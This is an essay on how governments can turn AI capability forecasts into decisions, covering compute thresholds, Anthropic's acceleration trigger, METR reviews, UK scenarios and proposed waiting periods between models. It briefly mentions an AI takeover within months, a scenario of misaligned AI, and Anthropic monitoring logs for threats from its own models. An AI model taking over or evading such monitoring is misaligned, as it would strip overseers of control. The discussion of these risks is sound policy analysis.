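In February 2026 the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting launched a competition to turn forecasts into advice that a minister could use. The Centre's forecasters supplied five forecasts about the next 18 to 24 months, covering the autonomy of AI agents, jobs in British finance and IT, a possible AI market crash, G20 decisions on autonomous weapons, and biological threats that language models could make easier to carry out.

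Each entrant chose one forecast and wrote a few pages of advice for the relevant Secretary of State. The advice had to explain the issue, set out up to three options with their costs and risks, and recommend one. Doing nothing could be one of the options. Entrants could disagree with the forecast if they explained why.

The short format reflects how little time officials have. The Swift Centre's organiser describes a policy official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. They also divide a government decision into eight stages, from someone identifying an issue to officials drafting a law. Most AI safety work stops after the second stage, when researchers and campaigners publicise the issue. In the organiser's experience, going straight to a leader with specific options, or even a finished draft law, works better. Good advice also explicitly predicts what is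 likely to happen and how much the proposed action would change that.

The competition drew 29 submissions. Judges with experience in fields such as energy, national security and AI policy graded them, and the centre planned to send the best to decision-makers. The entries it singled out included a plan to limit India's exposure to a crash in the AI chip market and a British doctrine on autonomous weapons.

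The competition showed that people outside government can turn a forecast into a short brief within about five weeks. But it did not test whether such briefs improve decisions. Testing that would require giving some officials a brief with the forecast and others the same brief without it, then comparing their choices.

### Do institutions set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects on society will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the models improve. If so, an official who knows when AI will reach some level of ability still knows little about when daily life will change.

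Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two other groups. One group, which includes many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics, expects superintelligence to remove every obstacle. The other treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues think institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform.

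Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years, so anyone who extrapolated only AI's scientific ability would expect cures too early. They then ask how to make the trials faster, for instance by replacing some tests with computer simulations. Amodei wants much the same reform. He writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and urges regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI predictions of toxicity or the right dose. People who disagree about how fast AI will change society can therefore support the same policy.

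Kapoor and colleagues also want resilience to become central to managing AI's risks, and call it the most neglected defence today. Resilience is society's ability to withstand failures and attacks and recover from them. A hospital benefits from being able to keep treating patients when its computers fail, whether that happens in 2027 or 2035.

One reply is that slow adoption by institutions delays many of AI's benefits but does much less to delay attacks from outside. A criminal can use AI to attack a hospital's network tomorrow, even if the hospital takes years to adopt AI itself. Amodei's example of Mythos Preview is a risk of this kind.

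Adoption may not be slow even where mistakes are dangerous. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that adoption in safety-critical fields lags far behind invention. But in *Load-Bearing* (2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky report that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, faster than operators can protect against the risks. Their report is evidence against the claim that adoption is slow, but it strengthens the case for resilience.

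Resilience is also attracting more money than one would expect for something called "neglected". Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to resilience, though the money won't protect anyone until it is spent well.

Kapoor and colleagues do not want governments to ignore the trend. They plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research, because they see a growing gap between such work and tasks that a computer can check. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. When METR added more open-ended tasks to its tests in November, Kapoor called it a welcome change, according to Newsroom America. His group disagrees with Amodei more about which measurements predict the effects of AI progress than about whether to measure it.

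### Acting without a date

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a good plan can't depend on when superintelligence arrives. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In his view, a plan is bad if it assumes we have longer than that, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. He has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it arrived in 2027, and concludes that people need more time. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

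Forecasting models give good reason to doubt any particular date. In its January post, METR pointed to a parameter in the AI Futures Project's model that controls how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Changing it can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on its true value. Decision-makers can plan for this much uncertainty by preparing for several futures. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios to help policymakers do so, and includes the possibility that capabilities stop improving.

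Even if the danger is serious enough to justify acting now, people can disagree about which action to take. Amodei wants to slow AI development, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, wants people to have its benefits, and believes that companies can build it safely. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that work on preventing risks needs time to catch up, and his November proposals include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

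It is also hard to argue for acting now without any view on timing. If a danger were certain to be fifty years away, many expensive preparations could wait. Anyone who wants to start immediately must think the danger is likely enough to arrive before preparations begun later would be ready. Judging this requires a rough probability but not a specific date.

### When does a forecast change a decision?

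Suppose preparing for some danger costs 10 and being unprepared when it arrives costs 100. If the probability of the danger is p, the expected loss from not preparing is 100p. Preparing is worthwhile when 100p is more than 10, or when p is above 10%.

| Probability | Expected loss if unprepared | Cost of preparing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 10 | Don't prepare |
| 30% | 30 | 10 | Prepare |
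| 60% | 60 | 10 | Prepare |

News that raises the probability from 5% to 30% changes the decision and reduces the expected cost by 20. A further rise to 60% might alarm people more, but it doesn't change this decision, because preparing was already the better choice at 30%.

Some disagreements between forecasters therefore don't matter to officials. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That whole range is well above 10%, so if this were the danger in the example, officials could ignore the disagreement within the project and concentrate on whether sceptics who put the chance at, say, 3% have the better arguments.

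Preparing for a danger is worthwhile if the probability of the danger exceeds a threshold, which is the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparing would avoid. If preparing costs 10 and would avoid a loss of 100, the threshold is 10%. If it would avoid only half that loss, the threshold doubles to 20%. If it would avoid the full loss and also bring benefits worth 6 whether or not the danger occurs, the net cost falls to 4 and the threshold to 4%.

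Preparation time also matters. If preparations take three months and clear warning signs would appear six months ahead, an official can wait even when the probability is 30%. If preparations take two years, waiting for clear signs would leave the country unprotected for most of the dangerous period. Trend forecasts are most useful for decisions that are slow to carry out, expensive and close to the threshold.

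### Energy, jobs, security and a pause

Most policy areas include some measures that make sense at almost any pace of progress and others that depend heavily on it.

| Policy area | Sensible at almost any pace | Sensitive to the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Making AI companies pay for price rises they cause | How many power stations and lines to build |
| Labour | Better data on how AI affects jobs | Permanent income support for many people |
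| Security | Backups and separate networks for critical systems | Expensive defences that work at machine speed |
| A pause | Working out how governments would enforce it | When to start it |

Energy planning depends much more on how fast companies add computing power than on what the models can do. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expects AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030, an average of roughly 35 gigawatts. But if OpenAI had 12 gigawatts in 2027 and its capacity then grew 2.5-fold a year, it alone would have about 190 gigawatts in 2030. Some of that capacity would be abroad, and the growth may well slow, but a planner would build a very different grid for each figure. Amodei's view that AI companies should pay for any increase in electricity prices doesn't depend on which figure is right.

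Labour policy depends more on how employers use AI than on benchmark scores. The same experts expect AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030, but AI that assists workers may not replace any of them. METR warned in its January post that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI automates. Even if people have to step in half as often, each failure will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

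Amodei's proposals for labour need different amounts of foresight. Governments can collect better data cheaply. Wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paying job, costs little if few people need it. Universal basic income would be far more expensive, and he would consider it only if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour on a large scale. Officials should check wage and employment data for evidence of such a reduction before adopting it.

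The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* describes how security threats could develop at three rates of AI progress. Even if AI plateaus, phishing messages become more convincing. If progress continues at its current pace, attackers use AI agents that probe systems on their own, and if it speeds up, attacks unfold faster than people can respond. The threat grows in all three cases, so officials don't need a precise forecast to justify separating critical systems from other networks, but they do need one to decide how much to spend on automated defences.

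A pause is different because people disagree so much about its harms and benefits. Suppose that it causes a loss of 60 and, because some countries refuse to join, prevents only half of a possible loss of 100. Even if the danger were certain, the pause would not be worthwhile, because it would prevent a loss of only 50. If the possible loss were 10,000, the same pause would be worthwhile whenever the probability of that loss was above 1.2%. If people think the possible loss is human extinction, news about the trend may hardly affect whether they support a pause, although it affects how urgently they want one.

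Amodei expects extremely powerful AI within a year or two if scaling laws continue, and he still opposes a pause. He and Christiano therefore disagree less about the speed of progress than about whether a pause would work and whether companies can build AI safely without one. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible. Evidence about safety methods could do more to settle this dispute than more data on capability trends.

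### What a non-specialist should understand

An official doesn't need to know how statisticians fit these curves. A one-hour briefing could cover the minimum:

- A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not how long AI can work alone, and it usually assumes a 50% success rate.
- Time horizons have been doubling every four to seven months, so last year's figure is probably several times too low.
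- The growth rate is more reliable than any single model's result, as ErnestScribbler's reanalysis confirmed.
- Abilities differ enormously between kinds of work. METR's January post put one Claude model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.
- Success on tests may not carry over to ordinary work, as Naam's comparison with companies' own tasks suggests.
- The most capable models may not be public yet.
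- A forecast date depends on the curve the forecaster chose and on what level of ability counts as the event.

Officials also need to know how long their own department would take to prepare, what that would cost, and how likely a danger must be before they would act, none of which AI forecasters can tell them. Specialist staff can follow the measurements in detail and tell officials when the danger becomes that likely.

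### False precision, misread charts and failed alarms

METR originally estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In the January post, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. An official who uses a gap of that size to judge which country is ahead is relying mostly on measurement error.

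Officials are better protected if they plan for a range of outcomes than for a single number. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. By March, she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. In November, the best models had time horizons of about 40 hours. A government that had planned for her whole range would have been better prepared for this than one that had planned only for 24 hours.

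METR's chart is also easy to misread. According to the journalist Derek Thompson, Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told *MIT Technology Review* that people were reading too much into it in "a bunch of ways". Thompson thinks a more careful reading suggests a more chaotic future than AI sceptics expect, but a smaller economic impact than most enthusiasts predict.

Misreading the chart can lead decision-makers to expect too much or too little from AI. A manager who takes a 40-hour horizon to mean a week of reliable, unsupervised work might lay off staff too soon. A legislator who learns that the figure mostly describes software tasks at a 50% success rate might ignore the chart and miss how fast horizons are rising. Employers also can't easily convert horizons into money. OpenAI found that the price of the jobs in SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software tasks, did not correlate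 with how often a model succeeded at them.

Exaggerated warnings can make people less willing to listen to later ones. Leicht argues that safety advocates overstated the harm AI could do in the near term, partly because they overlooked companies' incentives to make their models reasonably resistant to misuse. He thinks they lost credibility as a result. He also takes seriously the suspicion that predictions of rapid progress can help bring it about. Mowshowitz considers the danger real but is also concerned about overreaction. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility.

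Even accurate warnings will often look like false alarms. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives ten unrelated dangers a 30% chance each, with the same costs as in the earlier example. Preparing for all ten costs 100 and avoids an expected loss of 300, but on average seven of the dangers never arrive. An official who stops listening if the first three warnings come to nothing has a 34% chance (0.7³) of giving up on an accurate forecaster at that point. To judge a forecaster fairly, officials need a probability and a deadline with every warning, and they need to keep a record of every warning.

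## How can rules and plans use trends without relying on one date?

A law can take effect when a measurement reaches a chosen level, instead of on a fixed date. Legislators then don't have to predict when AI will become dangerous, but they do have to choose a measurement that will still track the danger years later and decide who will do the measuring.

### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

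Compute makes a convenient threshold because developers know roughly how much a training run will use before they start it, when there is no model to test yet. The AI Act therefore requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that a model will pass it.

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, then after two years a model trained with about a ninth of the threshold can match one trained at the threshold at the start. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, a hundredth is enough. The last column of the table shows a leading training run that starts exactly at the EU threshold and grows fivefold a year.

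| Years | Compute for the same performance, falling 3× a year | Falling 10× a year | Leading training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

Even at the slower rate, legislators would have to cut the threshold to a ninth of its current value within two years to keep covering the same level of ability. They would have to raise it 25-fold to keep covering only the most advanced models. The two resulting thresholds would differ by a factor of 225, so legislators have to decide what the threshold is for. Covering a fixed level of ability makes sense for a danger such as biological weapons, because a model that can help build one remains dangerous when many others can too. A rising threshold makes more sense for risks nobody has identified yet, which are most likely in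 the newest models.

Both laws allow corrections. The Commission can change the threshold and can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

Developers count their own training compute, and they have several ways to stay under a threshold. They can stop a training run just short of it, or distil a large model's abilities into a smaller one. They can also let a model compute for longer when it answers, which adds ability without adding training compute. SB 53 closes one gap by counting reinforcement learning and other later training. Outsiders would struggle to catch a false figure, since their estimates for closed models can easily be wrong by a factor of three.

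The threshold also works badly if the trend in compute breaks while abilities keep improving, as happened when OpenAI released GPT-5.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

A capability trigger is a commitment to act when AI reaches a set level of ability or effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes one for automated AI research. This commitment applies if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" of progress.

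Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as an observed or expected doubling of the pace. The new pace must be double both what the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that continuing the trend would probably bring greater acceleration.

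Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and methods each improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold. If compute still grew only threefold, methods would have to improve 27-fold, as much as they used to in three years, and a fixed compute threshold would become outdated three times as fast.

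Published judgements on whether Anthropic had met this threshold changed within days. The dates and wording of the company's share prospectus come from *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Document | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Speed-up below a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
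| 5 November | METR's review of the risk report | Plausibly crossed by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra's essay | Already crossed |
| 9 November | Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not met by this model, though uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Met, judging by expected future models and the overall pace |

Cotra compared Anthropic's definition with METR's assessment that progress had roughly doubled and that AI had caused most of the current acceleration. Her reading is strong on the cause, because Anthropic's definition requires only that AI's role be plausible, but weaker on the baseline, which is the fastest pace the company could sustain without AI. Anthropic's best models gained about 12 ECI points a year before late 2025 and have gained about 24 a year since. If the baseline is 12, the company has reached the threshold of 24. But Anthropic was fairly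 confident in August that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up. If those factors alone could have sustained 18 points a year, the threshold would be 36.

METR's review shows how close the estimates of Anthropic's acceleration were to the threshold of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the August report was just below 2, and that Anthropic considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Still, Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR's benchmark estimate of the speed-up had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which is far too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

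Anthropic can act before an acceleration shows up in test scores, which only measure existing models, by counting expected progress. The company admitted in its prospectus that it had previously identified an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check the forecasts behind its November decision. Anthropic didn't name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected from them, and it redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment.

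### What happens when a company meets its own threshold?

The policy did not require Anthropic to stop on 10 November. An earlier version committed the company to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February, arguing that a company that stopped alone would let less careful competitors take the lead.

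The policy now commits Anthropic to work on much stronger security, log all critical AI development, and use AI to search the logs for threats, including threats from its own models. Anthropic must also test its models' alignment and publish the results, subject to outside review. The company would delay development if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model. Such evidence would be hard to find, because GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index.

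The argument about competitors is reasonable, but every leading company can make it, and if they all do, none of them will stop. A law that applied to all of them would remove this reason for continuing.

Anthropic also controls the trigger. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer, Sam McCandlish, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. The company can also change how the trigger is defined. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report, and Anthropic (2026) published four new versions of the policy between April and July. Such changes may be improvements, and the board has to approve them, but the company could also loosen the threshold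 this way.

The company has incentives both for and against finding that AI has doubled the pace. Such a finding brings extra safety work and attention from regulators, but it also helps the company attract investors as it prepares to sell shares.

### Why a trigger needs a warning margin

Suppose the true speed-up is exactly 2 and estimates have about the same margin of error as METR's. An estimate would then fall below 2 about half the time, and below 1.5 about one time in twenty. A company that wants a 95% chance of noticing a speed-up of 2 should therefore act when its estimate reaches about 1.5. This threshold would cause some false alarms, because the estimate would still reach 1.5 about 15% of the time if the true speed-up were only 1.3.

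Rules and plans need a further margin because risk reports lag behind the models they cover. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. A change just after that date could go unreported for seven months. Anthropic has promised faster updates when it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but this doesn't cover risks it fails to notice. METR published its review of the July models almost four months after the date it covered. If time horizons double every 131 days, they would have grown about 1.8-fold in that time.

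A government can work out its margin by counting backwards from the capability level it is preparing for. Suppose it wants new safeguards in place by the time AI reaches a 50% time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The safeguards take six months to set up, measurements arrive two months late, and the true horizon may be twice the measured one. To allow for all three, the government has to start when the latest measured horizon, doubled and then projected eight months ahead, reaches 167 hours.

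| Doubling time | Growth in eight months | Measured horizon at which to start |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.2× | 38 hours |
| 131 days | 3.6× | 23 hours |
| 89 days | 6.6× | 13 hours |

By November, the best models had a time horizon of about 40 hours, so this government would already be late at any of the three rates. To know that, it needs a rough growth rate but not a forecast date. The safeguards will be ready early if the trend slows, but may be late despite the margin if it speeds up.

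Starting early is easier to justify when the first steps are cheap. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards. For instance, a rule could require monthly measurements and outside review at a speed-up of 1.5, and the most expensive security work only at 2.

A margin doesn't help if a test can no longer measure progress. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests for automated research have become saturated. A rule should therefore specify what happens when a test becomes saturated, for example by treating the threshold as met until the developer shows otherwise.

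### The UK's five scenarios

Governments also make plans that no single measurement can trigger, such as those for training teachers or reforming benefits. Officials can test these plans against several possible futures. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, describes five such futures.

| Scenario | AI abilities by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
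| Slow Burn | Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Same as above | Wider adoption, considerable job losses and many harms that security measures struggle to contain |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most humans at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom, with people still involved in most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | Same as above | Widespread job losses, with profits going mostly overseas |
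| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Strong growth, widespread job losses and severe risks from misaligned AI |

The office built its original set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It chose five major uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. The 2026 update separates job losses from adoption, making six uncertainties.

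The office gives no probabilities, but officials can still compare policies by regret, which is the difference between a policy's cost and the cost of the best policy in the same future. The example below uses invented costs for a programme to help workers who lose their jobs. Each cost includes both the programme and the harm it fails to prevent.

| Policy | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off | Largest regret |
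|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| Start small, ready to expand | 5 | 20 | 45 | 15 |
| Full programme now | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Starting small is never more than 15 worse than the best choice, so it is the safest option for an official who has no idea which future is coming. But if officials ruled out a slowdown and put the chance of a take-off above 40%, the full programme would have the lower expected cost. The office avoids false precision by leaving out probabilities, but it also leaves out information that could decide an expensive choice.

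Progress since June has given little support to the two slow scenarios, at least on abilities. The office cited a time horizon of 12 hours, which had risen to about 40 hours by November. The record ECI score also rose, from 162.5 to 174. But models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees, so abilities have not clearly reached the level described in the middle pair of scenarios. The scenarios within each pair differ mainly in adoption, security and jobs, which capability scores don't measure.

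The scenarios seem to cover fast progress poorly. Take-Off is the only one in which AI outperforms experts at virtually everything, yet the AI Futures Project's forecasters think that could well happen before 2028. A department that treats Take-Off as a remote possibility might plan for 2030 and have two years less than it expected. The scenario also combines very fast progress with weak safety and international rivalry, so officials can't use it to test their plans against a future in which AI takes off but governments cooperate, or one in which governments deliberately slow it down.

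The office expects the future to mix elements of several scenarios and perhaps to move from one to another. Departments therefore need to agree in advance which measurements would make them switch plans. Otherwise they can choose whichever scenario suits the policy they already have. Scenarios also go out of date. The office developed its first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025, by which time the longest time horizon had grown from a few minutes to about two hours.

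### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's November proposal for US legislation would limit the speed of progress directly. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the most advanced development. One limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

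The wait matters more the faster a company develops its models. The table compares a company's pace with and without the rule, assuming that each model helps build the next and that work on the next one stops during the wait.

| Time to build each model | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 75% | 67% |
| 90 days | 60% | 50% |
| 30 days | 33% | 25% |

Even if AI could build its successor in a day, a company could complete only about six successors a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. The real slowdown would be smaller than in the table, because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait. Legislators would not have to predict when recursive self-improvement will begin, and if progress slowed, few models would be strong enough to trigger the rule.

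The rule depends on what counts as "much stronger". If the threshold were ten ECI points above the previous model, a company could improve its models by nine points at a time and never wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a wait. They would also need access to internal models, since a company could use one for research without releasing it. Evaluators inside the company could check for such use if the law gave them the right to see which models its researchers use.

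Companies' proposals often leave such details open. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an OpenAI plan for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state laws than on how to measure risks, define thresholds or set up assessors.

A wait also reduces risk only if people can find and fix problems in that time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If safety researchers don't know how to tell whether a model is safe, 90 days may not be enough to find out, and a fixed wait would end anyway.

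### Is it regulatory capture?

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. The charge is worth taking seriously because Anthropic is among the leaders and large companies can afford evaluators and auditors more easily than small ones. Karpf, who also objects to the industry regulating itself, notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September plan. Support from rivals suggests that the plan doesn't favour Anthropic alone, but we would also expect that support if the leading companies all wanted protection from newcomers.

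Whether the wait protects Anthropic depends on how the law defines a stronger model. If regulators compared each model with the same company's previous one, a smaller competitor would have to wait at every large step while catching up, which would help the leaders stay ahead. If they compared it with the strongest model from any company that had already been through a wait, only the leaders would have to wait, and competitors could catch up without delay. Legislators who suspect regulatory capture could therefore insist on the second definition and have someone other than the companies measure the models.
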